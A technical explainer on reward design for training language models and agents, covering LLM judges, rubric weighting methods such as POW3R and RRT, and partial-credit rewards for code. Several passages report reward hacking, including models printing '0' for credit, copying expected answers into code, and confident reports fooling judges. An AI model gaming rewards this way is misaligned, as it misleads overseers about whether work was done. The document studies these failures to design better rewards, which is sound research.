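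Without the official answer, judges still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before on a mathematics question and a civics question, where they could work out the answer themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread between answers shrank to about a third of its previous size.

Judges may therefore look more reliable on exam answers with a known solution than they would on agents' runs. With an exam answer, the judge only has to compare two short texts, whereas an agent's run can be long and can succeed by a route nobody wrote down. Lin's essay questions are closer to open-ended work, and there the judges placed all six writers within four percentage points of each other, whatever guidance they had. Without human markers, Lin could not say whether the essays were equally good or the judges had failed to distinguish them. The pipeline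 is a favourable case because its maintainers know the true cause. When an agent investigates a new fault, its judge has no known answer to compare with.

### Judging the steps inside a run

Steps are harder still to label, because the judge has to decide what each action contributed. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs for *AgentProcessBench* by agents that used tools such as web search, file access and customer-service systems. Experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps +1 if it was correct and helped, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. A search that hits a dead link gets 0, so agents aren't penalised for reasonable exploration.

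After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or starts an unrelated part of the task. This is the reverse of error carried forward. The agent that wrongly blamed the network would get −1 for its diagnosis and for the sound retry code it then wrote. If it reread the log and withdrew the diagnosis, that step would get +1.

Two experts labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see labels from three language models, which may have raised their agreement. When other annotators relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels, they matched the final labels on 84% of steps.

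Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges, none of them among today's strongest. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its reasoning mode, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, but going by the benchmark's counts, a judge that labelled every step +1 would score a little over 60%. Several of the smaller models scored lower than that. The models leaned towards positive labels and had most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled as helpful.

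Finding where a run went wrong is harder. The best judge identified the first mistake, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs, and the best open model did so in 52.0%. One mistake can turn a whole series of labels negative, so a judge that finds it several steps late can still label most of the run correctly, even though the few steps it gets wrong matter most for assigning credit.

The rule about later steps also affects how useful the labels are. Fan and colleagues had judges pick the best of eight attempts at research tasks, using predicted success and then step labels. When the judges dropped the rule and labelled each step on its own merits, the accuracy of their picks fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode, and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash Preview. With DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, it rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Every percentage in this test is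 a multiple of 1/53, which suggests there were only 53 tasks. If so, the rise is a difference of two tasks and the largest fall a difference of seven. The rule probably helps judges that can trace the consequences of a mistake, but the evidence is weak.

### Choosing and calibrating a grader

These results suggest a procedure for someone about to grade agent runs:

1. Let programs check whatever they can, such as test results and changed files. Give the judge only the remaining criteria, with a reference answer wherever one exists.
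2. Choose 30 to 100 runs that cover every score, and have two people mark all of them independently. Where they often disagree, rewrite the scoring guide before testing any judge.
3. Have each candidate judge mark the same runs, plus an empty run and a perfect one. Compare average marks, use of the scale and errors on each criterion, as well as correlation. Count wrongly passed runs separately from wrongly failed ones.
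4. Reword the prompt and reverse the order of the criteria. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, reversing the questions nearly halved the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose a higher rating over the one below it.
5. If marks on different criteria look suspiciously alike, ask about each criterion in a separate call. This roughly halved halo in Sunkavalli's test.
6. Correct the average gap between the judge and the people, then check on new runs that the correction holds for both weak and strong work. If it doesn't, rewrite the prompt or choose another judge.
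7. Fix the judge's version, and use one judge for all the rollouts in a group. Before any update, mark a fixed set of runs with both versions. In Sunkavalli's data 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes, but the smallest, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100.

A calibrated judge may still be too inaccurate to apply a pass mark. With the most severe of the cheap judges, 56% of the essays in Sunkavalli's study failed despite having passing human scores. Calibrating the judge on 100 essays to correct its severity cut this to 10%, but another 16% of the essays then passed when they should have failed.

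All of these studies used work that nobody had optimized for the judge's score, but training optimizes for that score. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, perhaps those with reports confidently stating that every test passed. That judge would look excellent in an audit of ordinary work. But on a task that the policy always fails, about 8% of groups of eight runs will contain at least one that the judge wrongly passes. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the other groups give no signal, so everything the policy learns from the task comes from the judge's mistakes.

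## Combining many verdicts into one reward

When a single verdict decides the whole reward, one mistake by the judge can reverse it. If the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, each mistake changes only part of the reward. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, show that if a judge's errors on K criteria are independent, the variance of the average verdict is at most 1/(4K). For ten criteria that is 0.025, compared with up to 0.25 for one overall verdict. Averaging helps less when the errors have a common cause, such as a confident tone in a report that sways the judge on every criterion.

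Averaging also changes what the policy learns to do, because it rewards incomplete work. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each criterion, a report that meets nine of ten criteria has an expected reward of 0.86. If only complete reports should count, a single overall verdict is a more accurate training signal for reports like this one, as long as it wrongly passes them less than about three quarters of the time. Averaged verdicts can still work well in practice. Dash and colleagues trained on them and raised scores by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, an instruction-following test that programs can grade without a judge.

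### The weighted sum

The usual reward is the share of the rubric's points that a rollout earns:

R_i = Σ w_j G_ij / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the number of points for criterion j, and G_ij is 1 if rollout i meets it and 0 otherwise. If the criterion describes a mistake, G_ij is 1 when the rollout avoids it. In GRPO this has the same effect as subtracting points for the mistake, since the two rewards differ only by an added constant and a common scale factor. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary right-or-wrong reward is the special case with one criterion.

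Suppose an agent has to write an incident report after each data pipeline failure. The rubric gives one point each for saying when the failure began, explaining its cause and listing the damaged records. Report A gives the time and the cause, report B the time and the records, and report C the cause and the records. All three score 2/3, so GRPO gives them the same advantage.

How often a weighted sum gives two answers the same score depends on the rubric. In one check by Yazdani and colleagues, this happened for 2.5% of answer pairs on a medical dataset, 13% on one science dataset and 60% on another.

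Many criteria also have no effect on the update. If every rollout in a group meets a criterion, or none does, it adds the same amount to every reward and disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, sampled answers from two policies before rubric training. They found that 17–26% of the criteria were met by every rollout and another 20–33% by none. The human-assigned weights were almost uncorrelated with how much the verdicts varied, so an important criterion can still provide no training signal for the current policy.

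### Weights from importance, difficulty or variation

Weights traditionally reflect how important each criterion is. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a language model to help set them. The model compares every pair of criteria and revises comparisons that contradict each other. Training a small model with these weights improved its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares whole answers, by 40.87% over the untrained model, compared with 14.12% for equal weights. The number of comparisons grows quickly, to 190 for a rubric of 20 criteria, and the language model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as medicine.

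Other methods give more weight to criteria that the policy often misses. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains general agents, makes each weight proportional to c + (1 − p), where p is the share of rollouts that meet the criterion and c is a constant. *MetaRubric* (2026) pools similar criteria when it shifts weight, because failures on any single criterion are too rare to measure reliably. It limits each shift by the smallest gap between the rubric's severity levels.

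Weights can also depend on how much the verdicts vary within the current group. Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, call their version DIVA. For yes-or-no verdicts it makes the weight proportional to the variance, p(1 − p), plus a tiny constant, and ignores the assigned points. Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, keeps the points and multiplies them by a factor:

factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × (standard deviation of the criterion's verdicts / average standard deviation in its category)

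POW3R keeps the factor between 0.67 and 1.5, adjusts it gradually and gives every category of criteria the same total weight.

The table compares these rules using an example with eight rollouts and three criteria in one category, worth 5, 2 and 3 points. Seven rollouts meet the first criterion, four meet the second and none meets the third. The table uses c = 0.125 for the difficulty rule and, for POW3R, the values its factors would eventually reach. Percentages are rounded.

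| Basis for the weights | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned points | 50% | 20% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Difficulty | 13% | 31% | 56% | 0.40 |
| Variation alone (DIVA) | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.44 |
| Points and variation (POW3R) | 53% | 27% | 19% | 1.95 |

Only the last column affects this group's advantages, because no rollout meets the third criterion and it cancels out. The difficulty rule puts over half the weight on that criterion, which has no effect until a rollout meets it and gets a large reward. The difficulty rule and DIVA both make the second criterion count more than twice as much as the first, which reverses the examiner's priorities. POW3R narrows the gap between those two criteria but keeps their order.

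Tyagi and colleagues tested POW3R on questions about images and on HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. They trained three models on each and averaged three runs per setting. Models trained with POW3R had mean rubric scores 1.6 to 3.1 points higher than those trained with a plain weighted sum. Balancing the categories explains part of this, since POW3R beat a balanced sum with fixed weights by only 0.8 to 2.2 points. The share of answers that met every required criterion rose by about 2 points on the image questions, but barely changed for two of the three models on HealthBench.

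POW3R also increased the spread of rewards within groups by 25–37%, but GRPO divides by that spread, so the increase alone cannot strengthen the update. The same problem affects an argument in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), which found that a weighted average over all criteria varied less within groups than separate scores for accuracy, completeness and three other qualities, and concluded that averaging weakens the training signal.

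Judge noise is a more serious problem for weights based on variation. If a judge effectively passes half the rollouts at random on a vague criterion, the variance is as high as it can be. *RAR^2* (2026) therefore separates lasting differences between answers from changes in the verdict on the same answer. Yazdani and colleagues flipped verdicts on 30% of the criteria and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those from a plain count of the clean verdicts, where 1 is a perfect match. At one level of noise on the medical data, the plain count scored 0.50, POW3R 0.44 and DIVA 0.39.

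### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

All these rules give a criterion the same weight for every rollout in a group. Yazdani and colleagues instead treat the verdicts as evidence about a rollout's quality, a method they call Rubric Response Theory (RRT). Each training step has five parts:

1. A network reads the prompt and each criterion, and predicts the criterion's discrimination a_j and difficulty b_j. Before training starts, the researchers fit this network to verdicts on earlier rollouts.
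2. The policy produces eight rollouts for each prompt, and a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion.
3. A search finds the quality z_i that is most probable given all of rollout i's verdicts.
4. GRPO uses z_i as the reward.
5. With the qualities held fixed, the network takes one small step towards parameters that make the observed verdicts more probable.

Because the network works from text, it can assign parameters to criteria that were not in its training data. Its predictions are rough, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.48 between predicted and observed difficulty.

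The probability that rollout i meets criterion j is

P_ij = Φ(a_j(z_i − b_j))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. Under local independence, the likelihood of all the verdicts is the product over the criteria of

P_ij^G_ij × (1 − P_ij)^(1 − G_ij)

Because of the exponents, the factor is P_ij for each criterion the rollout meets and 1 − P_ij for each one it misses. RRT multiplies this likelihood by a prior, exp(−z_i²/2), which makes extreme values of z_i less probable. It then takes the z_i that maximizes the product.

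The prior stays centred on zero throughout training, so the estimated difficulties tend to fall as the policy improves. The reward is therefore useful for comparing rollouts of the same policy, but its average, whether rising or flat, is a poor measure of progress.

### Why the curve affects the ranking

With a logistic curve F, the most probable quality is the solution of

Σ a_j G_ij = Σ a_j F(a_j(z − b_j)) + z

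The left side is the total of the rollout's verdicts, weighted by discrimination. The right side increases with z and is the same function for every rollout, so a higher total always means higher quality. Difficulty can change the gaps between rollouts but not their order. This property makes the weighted total a sufficient statistic. It would also leave reports A, B and C tied if their criteria had equal discriminations.

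The normal curve breaks such ties. Let u = a(z − b) and let φ be the normal density. Meeting a criterion raises the estimate by aφ(u)/Φ(u), and missing it lowers the estimate by aφ(u)/(1 − Φ(u)). The sum of these two changes, ignoring sign, measures how much the verdict matters. With a logistic curve the sum is always a. With the normal curve it is 1.6a when the difficulty equals the rollout's quality and 2.4a when u is 2 or −2. Verdicts matter more on criteria that are much too easy or too hard for the rollout because one of the two outcomes is very unlikely.

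Suppose the three criteria for incident reports all have a discrimination of 1, with difficulties of −1 for the time, 0 for the cause and 1 for the records. For report A, the time pushes the estimate up by 0.18 and the cause by 0.59, while the missing records push it down by 0.43. The prior pulls it down by 0.34, and the forces balance at a quality of 0.34. The same calculation for all eight patterns gives:

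| What the report includes | Weighted sum | RRT quality |
|---|---|---|
| Time, cause and records | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Time and records (B) | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Time and cause (A) | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Cause and records (C) | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Records only | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| Time only | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Cause only | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| None of them | 0.00 | −1.07 |

Report C ranks below A and B although it meets the two hardest criteria. It omits the time, which a good report would almost certainly give, and this lowers its estimate by 1.73. RRT does not simply add a bonus for meeting hard criteria, and a maintainer might well prefer report C.

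The normal curve separated 83% of the pairs whose members met the same number of criteria in Yazdani and colleagues' medical data, and 39% in one of their science datasets. The logistic curve separated none of them, because this test gave every criterion the same discrimination.

### How much a verdict reveals

Fisher information measures how much a verdict is expected to reveal about quality before the judge gives it:

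I_j(z) = a_j² φ(u)² / [P(1 − P)]

A criterion's information about quality peaks at 0.64a_j², when quality equals difficulty and the outcome is least predictable. Doubling the discrimination a_j makes the peak four times as high but halves the range of qualities over which the criterion is informative.

For a report with a quality of 0.3, the time contributes 0.34 to the information, the cause 0.62 and the records 0.53. The prior adds 1, so the standard error is about 1/√2.48, or 0.63. The qualities of reports A, B and C differ by at most 0.12, far less than this error. GRPO does not account for the error and divides each quality's difference from the group mean by the group's spread, so a group containing only these three reports would get advantages of 0.44, 0.94 and −1.38. Breaking a tie gives the policy a training signal, but the signal may be mostly noise.

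Information can also be used to save money on judging. RRT first judges the criterion with the most total information over the group, updates the estimated qualities and then chooses again. With eight incident reports, it starts with the cause. Suppose six reports explain the cause and two do not. The estimated quality is now 0.51 for each of the six and −0.51 for each of the two. At these qualities, the records criterion would provide 4.0 units of information in total and the time criterion 2.8. The judge therefore checks the records next, and a tight budget could leave the time unchecked.

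When Yazdani and colleagues required a correlation of 0.95 with the advantages from full judging, this method could skip 21% of criteria, compared with 10% for random selection. They also trained with only half of the criteria judged, using a network they did not update. RRT then earned 73.9% of rubric points on average, about the same as the weighted sum with every criterion judged (73.8%). RRT earned 75.2% with full judging and 73.2% with half the criteria chosen at random. Judging half the criteria cut the time for a training step by 24–29%.

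### What happened in training

Yazdani and colleagues' main experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on four datasets. Two had automatically generated rubrics for medicine and science, another had science rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and RubricBench had rubrics written by people. The final scores, averaged over the datasets, were:

| Training reward | Share of rubric points earned |
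|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 70.0% |
| DIVA | 73.1% |
| Weighted sum | 73.8% |
| RRT, with difficulties from pass rates | 73.8–73.9% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
| RRT, with a fixed network | 75.2% |
| RRT, with a network updated during training | 75.5% |

RRT beat the weighted sum by 1.7 points, both on this measure and on the plain share of criteria met. POW3R, which needs no test model, achieved about half of that gain. Replacing the network's predictions with difficulties based on pass rates removed nearly all of RRT's gain. DIVA did worse than the weighted sum here, although Cook and colleagues had reported an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval. The two measures differ, and a points score puts DIVA at a disadvantage because DIVA ignores the points.

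The evidence for RRT's gain is weak because each condition had only one training run, and the researchers' confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between runs. Two other models met almost the same share of criteria under RRT as under the weighted sum: 59.2% against 59.4% for Qwen3.5-2B, and 53.8% against 53.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average gain across the three models was about half a point.

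The evidence on length is more consistent. RRT gave shorter median answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3.5-2B, the average of these medians grew by 134% under the weighted sum and by 22% under RRT, with nearly equal scores. If that result holds up, RRT could be worth using even where it doesn't raise the score. The experiments don't show why the lengths differ.

Other checks give reason to doubt that RRT measures quality better than a simple count. When the researchers hid one criterion and predicted which rollouts would meet it, RRT had an AUC of 0.658, and a plain average of the other verdicts did equally well. They also split each rubric into random halves and compared the rankings each half produced. The rank correlation was 0.12 to 0.27 for weighted sums and 0.25 to 0.28 for RRT, with the largest gain on the dataset where ties were common. Under either reward,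 the ranking depended heavily on which criteria were in the rubric.

Local independence held fairly well in the earlier check of these data, except among criteria with similar wording. RRT counts those criteria as separate evidence, so its estimate can be too certain when a rollout meets one requirement that is stated in several ways.

RRT also helps only with some kinds of judge error. A version that fitted its parameters directly to each rubric's verdicts scored 0.56 in the medical noise test above, compared with 0.50 for the plain count. But when the simulated judge was too lenient towards longer answers, this version did worse than the count in all 19 settings, because such leniency affects many criteria at once and so looks like quality.

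### A serious failure can still be outweighed

Yazdani and colleagues prove that meeting one more criterion always raises the RRT reward if the other verdicts and the parameters stay the same. The scoring is therefore compensatory, like the weighted sum.

Suppose the incident rubric also forbids the agent to alter the source data, and nearly every run obeys, so this criterion has a difficulty of −3. A run that alters the data but meets the other three criteria gets a quality of −0.18. A run that leaves the data unaltered and meets any two of the other three gets at least 0.25. RRT therefore penalizes the violation more than a plain count, which would score these two runs equally. But the run that altered the data still scores higher than one that left it unaltered and gave only the time, which gets −0.34. Only a conjunctive rule, which withholds the reward after any violation, would prevent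 this.

RRT also does not use the examiner's points. If two criteria have the same difficulty and discrimination, they affect the reward equally, even if one concerns data loss and the other layout. A criterion that is a good indicator of quality may still be a poor incentive, for instance if a policy can meet it without doing better work.

The training results could not reveal such exploitation, because the final scores were shares of rubric criteria met or points earned. Yazdani and colleagues also tested the trained models on HealthBench and ResearchQA, a set of research questions, but those benchmarks use rubrics too. RRT beat the weighted sum on them by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Tyagi and colleagues went a little further with POW3R by using a different judge for evaluation than for training and by testing on six outside image benchmarks, where POW3R scored between 0.1 points lower and 1.6 points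 higher than the weighted sum.

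## Deciding whether unfinished work should earn reward

An incident report that gives the time and cause of a failure but doesn't list the damaged records is still useful, so it can reasonably earn two thirds of the points. A correct diagnosis without a fix leaves a pipeline broken, but some trainers still reward the diagnosis to give the policy something to learn from when no rollout in a group succeeds. In the simplest version, the rollout keeps this credit however the task ends, rather than having it subtracted.

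Most of the evidence about rewarding unfinished work comes from programming problems. Each problem has a set of tests, so the share of tests a program passes is a ready-made partial score. Trainers call it a pass-rate reward.

### A plan that never finishes

Suppose a task has four steps and an agent can follow either of two plans. Plan A always stops after three steps. Plan B finishes the task half the time and otherwise stops after one step. With linear credit, the reward is the share of steps completed, so plan A earns 0.75 and plan B averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and training favours plan A even though it never finishes the task.

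Convex credit raises the share to a power, which makes the later steps worth more. Squaring the share doesn't change the result here, but cubing it does. Another option is a completion bonus like the one in *TheAgentCompany*, which gives half the reward for progress and half for finishing. The last column shows how often plan B would have to finish to earn as much as plan A.

| Reward | Plan A | Plan B | Break-even rate for plan B |
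|---|---|---|---|
| Linear credit | 0.750 | 0.625 | 67% |
| Squared credit | 0.563 | 0.531 | 53% |
| Cubed credit | 0.422 | 0.508 | 41% |
| Half for progress, half for finishing | 0.375 | 0.563 | 29% |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0.500 | Any rate above 0 |

The right power depends on how far an agent can get without finishing. If the task had ten steps and plan A completed nine of them, the power would have to be at least seven to favour plan B. The completion bonus would still favour plan B, because a run that never finishes can't earn more than half the reward.

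The same preference appears in GRPO's advantages. If the policy uses each plan half the time, a typical group of eight has four runs of plan A, two finished runs of plan B and two failed runs of plan B. With linear credit, each run of plan A gets an advantage of +0.23, and the runs of plan B average −0.23. The policy shifts towards plan A, and once every run follows it, every score is 0.75 and learning stops. With an all-or-nothing reward, plan A averages −0.58 and plan B averages +0.58.

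### Small credit can count as much as success

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so it can turn a small difference into a large advantage. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight completes two of the four steps, for a reward of 0.5, and the other seven complete one step each, for 0.25. The first rollout gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to succeed and the other seven had scored zero.

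Convex credit and completion bonuses don't change this, because a group with only two different scores always gives the same advantages, however far apart the scores are. The choice of reward matters only when a group has at least three levels of progress. For example, suppose one rollout finishes, one gets halfway and six complete a quarter of the task:

| Reward | Finished | Halfway | A quarter done |
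|---|---|---|---|
| Linear credit | 2.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Squared credit | 2.59 | 0.15 | −0.46 |
| Cubed credit | 2.63 | −0.08 | −0.42 |
| Half for progress, half for finishing | 2.62 | 0.00 | −0.44 |
| All or nothing | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

A trainer who wants small credit to stay small can skip dividing by the standard deviation. Reinforce leave-one-out (RLOO), a method similar to GRPO, only subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts. If one run gets halfway and the other seven get a quarter of the way, the halfway run receives 0.25, while a lone success among zeros receives 1. Convex credit also has its intended effect under RLOO, since squaring the scores before subtracting lowers the 0.25 to 0.19 and cubing them lowers it to 0.11.

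### Faster learning, but no better result

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pass-rate and all-or-nothing rewards while keeping everything else the same. They trained three models with GRPO, and one of them also with RLOO, on about 3,500 programming problems. Each run had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives the percentage of 403 new problems that the trained models solved in one attempt and within 16 attempts.

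| Model and method | One attempt, all or nothing | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, all or nothing | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the first model initially learned faster under the pass-rate reward, but the all-or-nothing run caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified the partial scores while full successes were rare, because it divides by the spread of the rewards.

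The final differences are small. In the first comparison, 15 test problems were solvable only after all-or-nothing training and 8 only after pass-rate training, a gap that chance could easily produce. Still, the pass-rate runs solved fewer problems within 16 attempts in all four comparisons, so there is no sign that partial credit helped the models solve harder problems. On 97% of the training problems, the two versions of the first model had the same result, either solved or unsolved.

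*Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, describes a similar trade-off. With a pass-rate reward, the trainers discarded a third as much data because its rewards were identical, and training was faster. But after 250 steps, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and the trainers did not adopt the reward.

### Why passing more tests may not be progress

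The pass-rate reward in the experiments by Li and colleagues did provide many partial scores. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% had at least three different values. To find out where these scores were pushing the policy, the researchers took an early checkpoint and 392 problems on which none of its 16 programs passed every test. They obtained a correct program for each problem from a stronger model. Then they made one small GRPO update using the 16 failed programs and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct program:

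Δ = log P(correct program after the update) − log P(correct program before it)

A positive Δ means the update made the correct program more likely. With pass-rate rewards, Δ clustered close to zero. In many groups, some failed programs pushed the policy towards the correct program and others pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled out. An all-or-nothing reward would have given exactly zero, because every program failed. When the researchers added a reworded correct program to each group, Δ became clearly more positive under both rewards.

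One of their example problems is to find, for every number in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12,345. One program multiplies the whole grid together and divides by each number in turn. It passes 84% of the tests before the numbers get so large that it runs out of time. Another program is closer to the efficient solution but passes fewer tests because it has a logic error. The pass-rate reward reinforces the first program, although the second would be easier to correct.

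To see how common this was, the researchers had a language model compare each failed program with the correct one and judge whether it needed a small repair or used an unsuitable approach, such as a different core algorithm or special rules that fit the tests. Both kinds appeared on 318 of the 392 problems. On 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the best program with an unsuitable approach passed more tests than the best repairable one. With other prompts and a second judge, the figure ranged from 28.8% to 37.4%.

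The pass rate is therefore of some use as a measure of progress, since the best repairable program did at least as well on almost two thirds of these problems. But the errors matter because GRPO reinforces programs that score above average. On 57.4% of all 392 problems, at least one program with an unsuitable approach had a positive advantage while a repairable one had a negative advantage. The 57.4% figure is less certain, because it fell as low as 21.5% with stricter prompts and the other judge.

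A program can pass most tests with a method that will never pass the rest, whereas reaching one of the pipeline's levels, such as naming the true cause of a fault, usually brings an agent closer to fixing it. Milestones on the way to a solution may therefore be a better basis for partial credit than the number of tests passed. Li and colleagues tested only contest-style Python problems and left agents' software work as an open question.

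### Changing the weights or the schedule

Li and colleagues also tried two ways of improving the pass-rate reward with the first model. When they gave harder tests more weight, the model solved 40.4% of problems in one attempt and 55.3% within 16, slightly less than with the all-or-nothing reward. When they used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and the all-or-nothing reward for the remaining 512, it solved 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as with the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

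Temporary partial credit did help in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on synthetic programming puzzles. The model received credit for each passed test for the first 100 steps, then switched to an all-or-nothing reward. After the switch, it improved faster and more steadily than a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward from the beginning, which sometimes got worse during training. The benefit appeared both on problems that the original model never solved and on ones it rarely solved.

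The results probably differ because the models started with different success rates. The models in the first study could already solve many of their training problems, so they could learn most of what they needed from full successes. On the puzzles, the all-or-nothing reward gave the model little to learn from. The switch also limits the damage from a poor partial score, because a plan that never finishes earns nothing after the warm-up.

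### Credit for programs that merely run

The clearest case of a model settling for partial credit comes from Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), whose *Agnostics* method trains models to write code in less common programming languages. They trained a small model to write Lua, with a reward of 1 for passing every test. In two further runs, they also gave 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. This was reasonable, since a program has to run before it can be right.

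The partial reward soon rose faster than the full one. The model often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed "0" every time. On held-out problems from the same source as the training data, the models from the two partial-credit runs solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the model trained without partial credit.

The gap was smaller on the researchers' main benchmark, at 18.6% and 20.2% against 23.0%. Some of this gap may be chance, because two repeats of the ordinary training in their tuning experiments scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The programs themselves and the large drop on the held-out problems are stronger evidence.

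Printing "0" is the clearest example of plan A. Suppose a real attempt at a problem passes every test 5% of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, and crashes otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, while a program that prints "0" always earns 0.2. To match that, real attempts would have to pass every test 10% of the time, with the same share of wrong answers.

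Lowering the credit from 0.2 to 0.01 would fix this comparison of expected rewards, but GRPO would undo much of the benefit. These experiments used groups of 32 rollouts. If one program runs and the other 31 crash, the one that runs gets an advantage of 5.57 whether the credit is 0.2 or 0.01. The lower credit helps only in groups that also contain a full success. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the problem, and the models learned to copy the expected answers into their code.

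*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) is even more generous. A program earns 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs, and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. Sijwali and Saha had noticed that about a quarter of failed programs printed nothing, often because of a missing print statement. But under this rule, a program that just prints "0" gets more than half the functional score even if it fails every test.

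In the pilot, the best version wrote valid syntax for 60% of 20 problems, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one problem. Two other versions fell to 15% and 25% valid syntax. The pilot used so few problems, and had no comparison that isolated the effect of partial credit, that it can't show whether the reward trained the model to solve problems or just to print something.

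### Correcting for many easy tests

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report much better results from a redesigned pass-rate reward. They first note that most tests are easy. On 53% of the problems, their model already passed more than 90% of the tests over 80% of the time before training. A pass-rate reward therefore depends mostly on tests the model has nearly mastered, just as nine checklist items for time management outweighed three for expertise.

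Their solution is to weight each test j by

w_j = exp(−2ρ_j) / N_j

Here ρ_j is the share of programs in the group that pass test j, and N_j is roughly the number of tests with a similar share. The numerator gives harder tests more weight. Dividing by N_j makes a hundred equally easy tests together count about as much as one such test.

In one of the researchers' examples, a problem has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while another passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

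| Reward | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Sum weighted by difficulty alone | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| Sum weighted by difficulty and number of similar tests | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Difficulty weights alone still favour the first program, because there are ten times as many easy tests. This may partly explain why extra weight for harder tests didn't help in the earlier comparison.

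The method changes two other things. It gives a separate reward for passing every test, and it subtracts the group average from each reward without dividing by the spread. In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one. Standard GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward reached 31.6% on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and the full method reached 40.4%. The researchers also tested the parts separately:

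| Credit for individual tests | On its own | With the separate reward for passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% | 35.8% |
| Weighted by difficulty | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| Weighted by difficulty and number of similar tests | 37.6% | 40.4% |

The plain pass rate did worse than standard GRPO when it was the only reward, which agrees with the earlier studies. About 3 of the 8.8 points gained come from changes to the all-or-nothing reward, which is no longer divided by the spread and is slightly lower when success takes more attempts. Partial credit accounts for the other 6 points or so, and most of that depends on correcting for the number of similar tests. Restoring the division by the spread in the full method lowered its score to 38.1%.

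When the model had one attempt per problem, the advantage over standard GRPO averaged just 1.3 points across the benchmarks. Li and colleagues also used that setting, so the two studies' findings conflict less than their headline results suggest. Partial credit may be more useful when a model can see which tests failed and try again, but the experiments don't rule out other explanations.

### Squaring the credit

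Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, also report gains, for a model that learns to revise its own programs. Their reward is

R = (k / n)²

where n is the number of tests and k is the number that the program passes before its first failure. Later successes don't count. If a program fails only the third of ten tests, its pass rate is 0.9 but its reward is (2/10)² = 0.04. If it fails only the ninth, its pass rate is the same but its reward is 0.64.

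The researchers compared this reward with a linear version, k/n, and with an all-or-nothing reward. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt on two sets from LiveCodeBench.

| Training reward | First set (167 problems) | Second set (175 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| All or nothing | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear credit | 68.2% | 59.9% |
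| Squared credit | 70.4% | 61.6% |

Most of the gain comes from giving any partial credit. Squaring it adds about 2 points, or three or four problems per set, which is too little to establish that squaring helps. Squaring also has no effect in groups with only two different scores, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Squared credit did not favour plan B over plan A, so it offers only mild protection against unfinished work.

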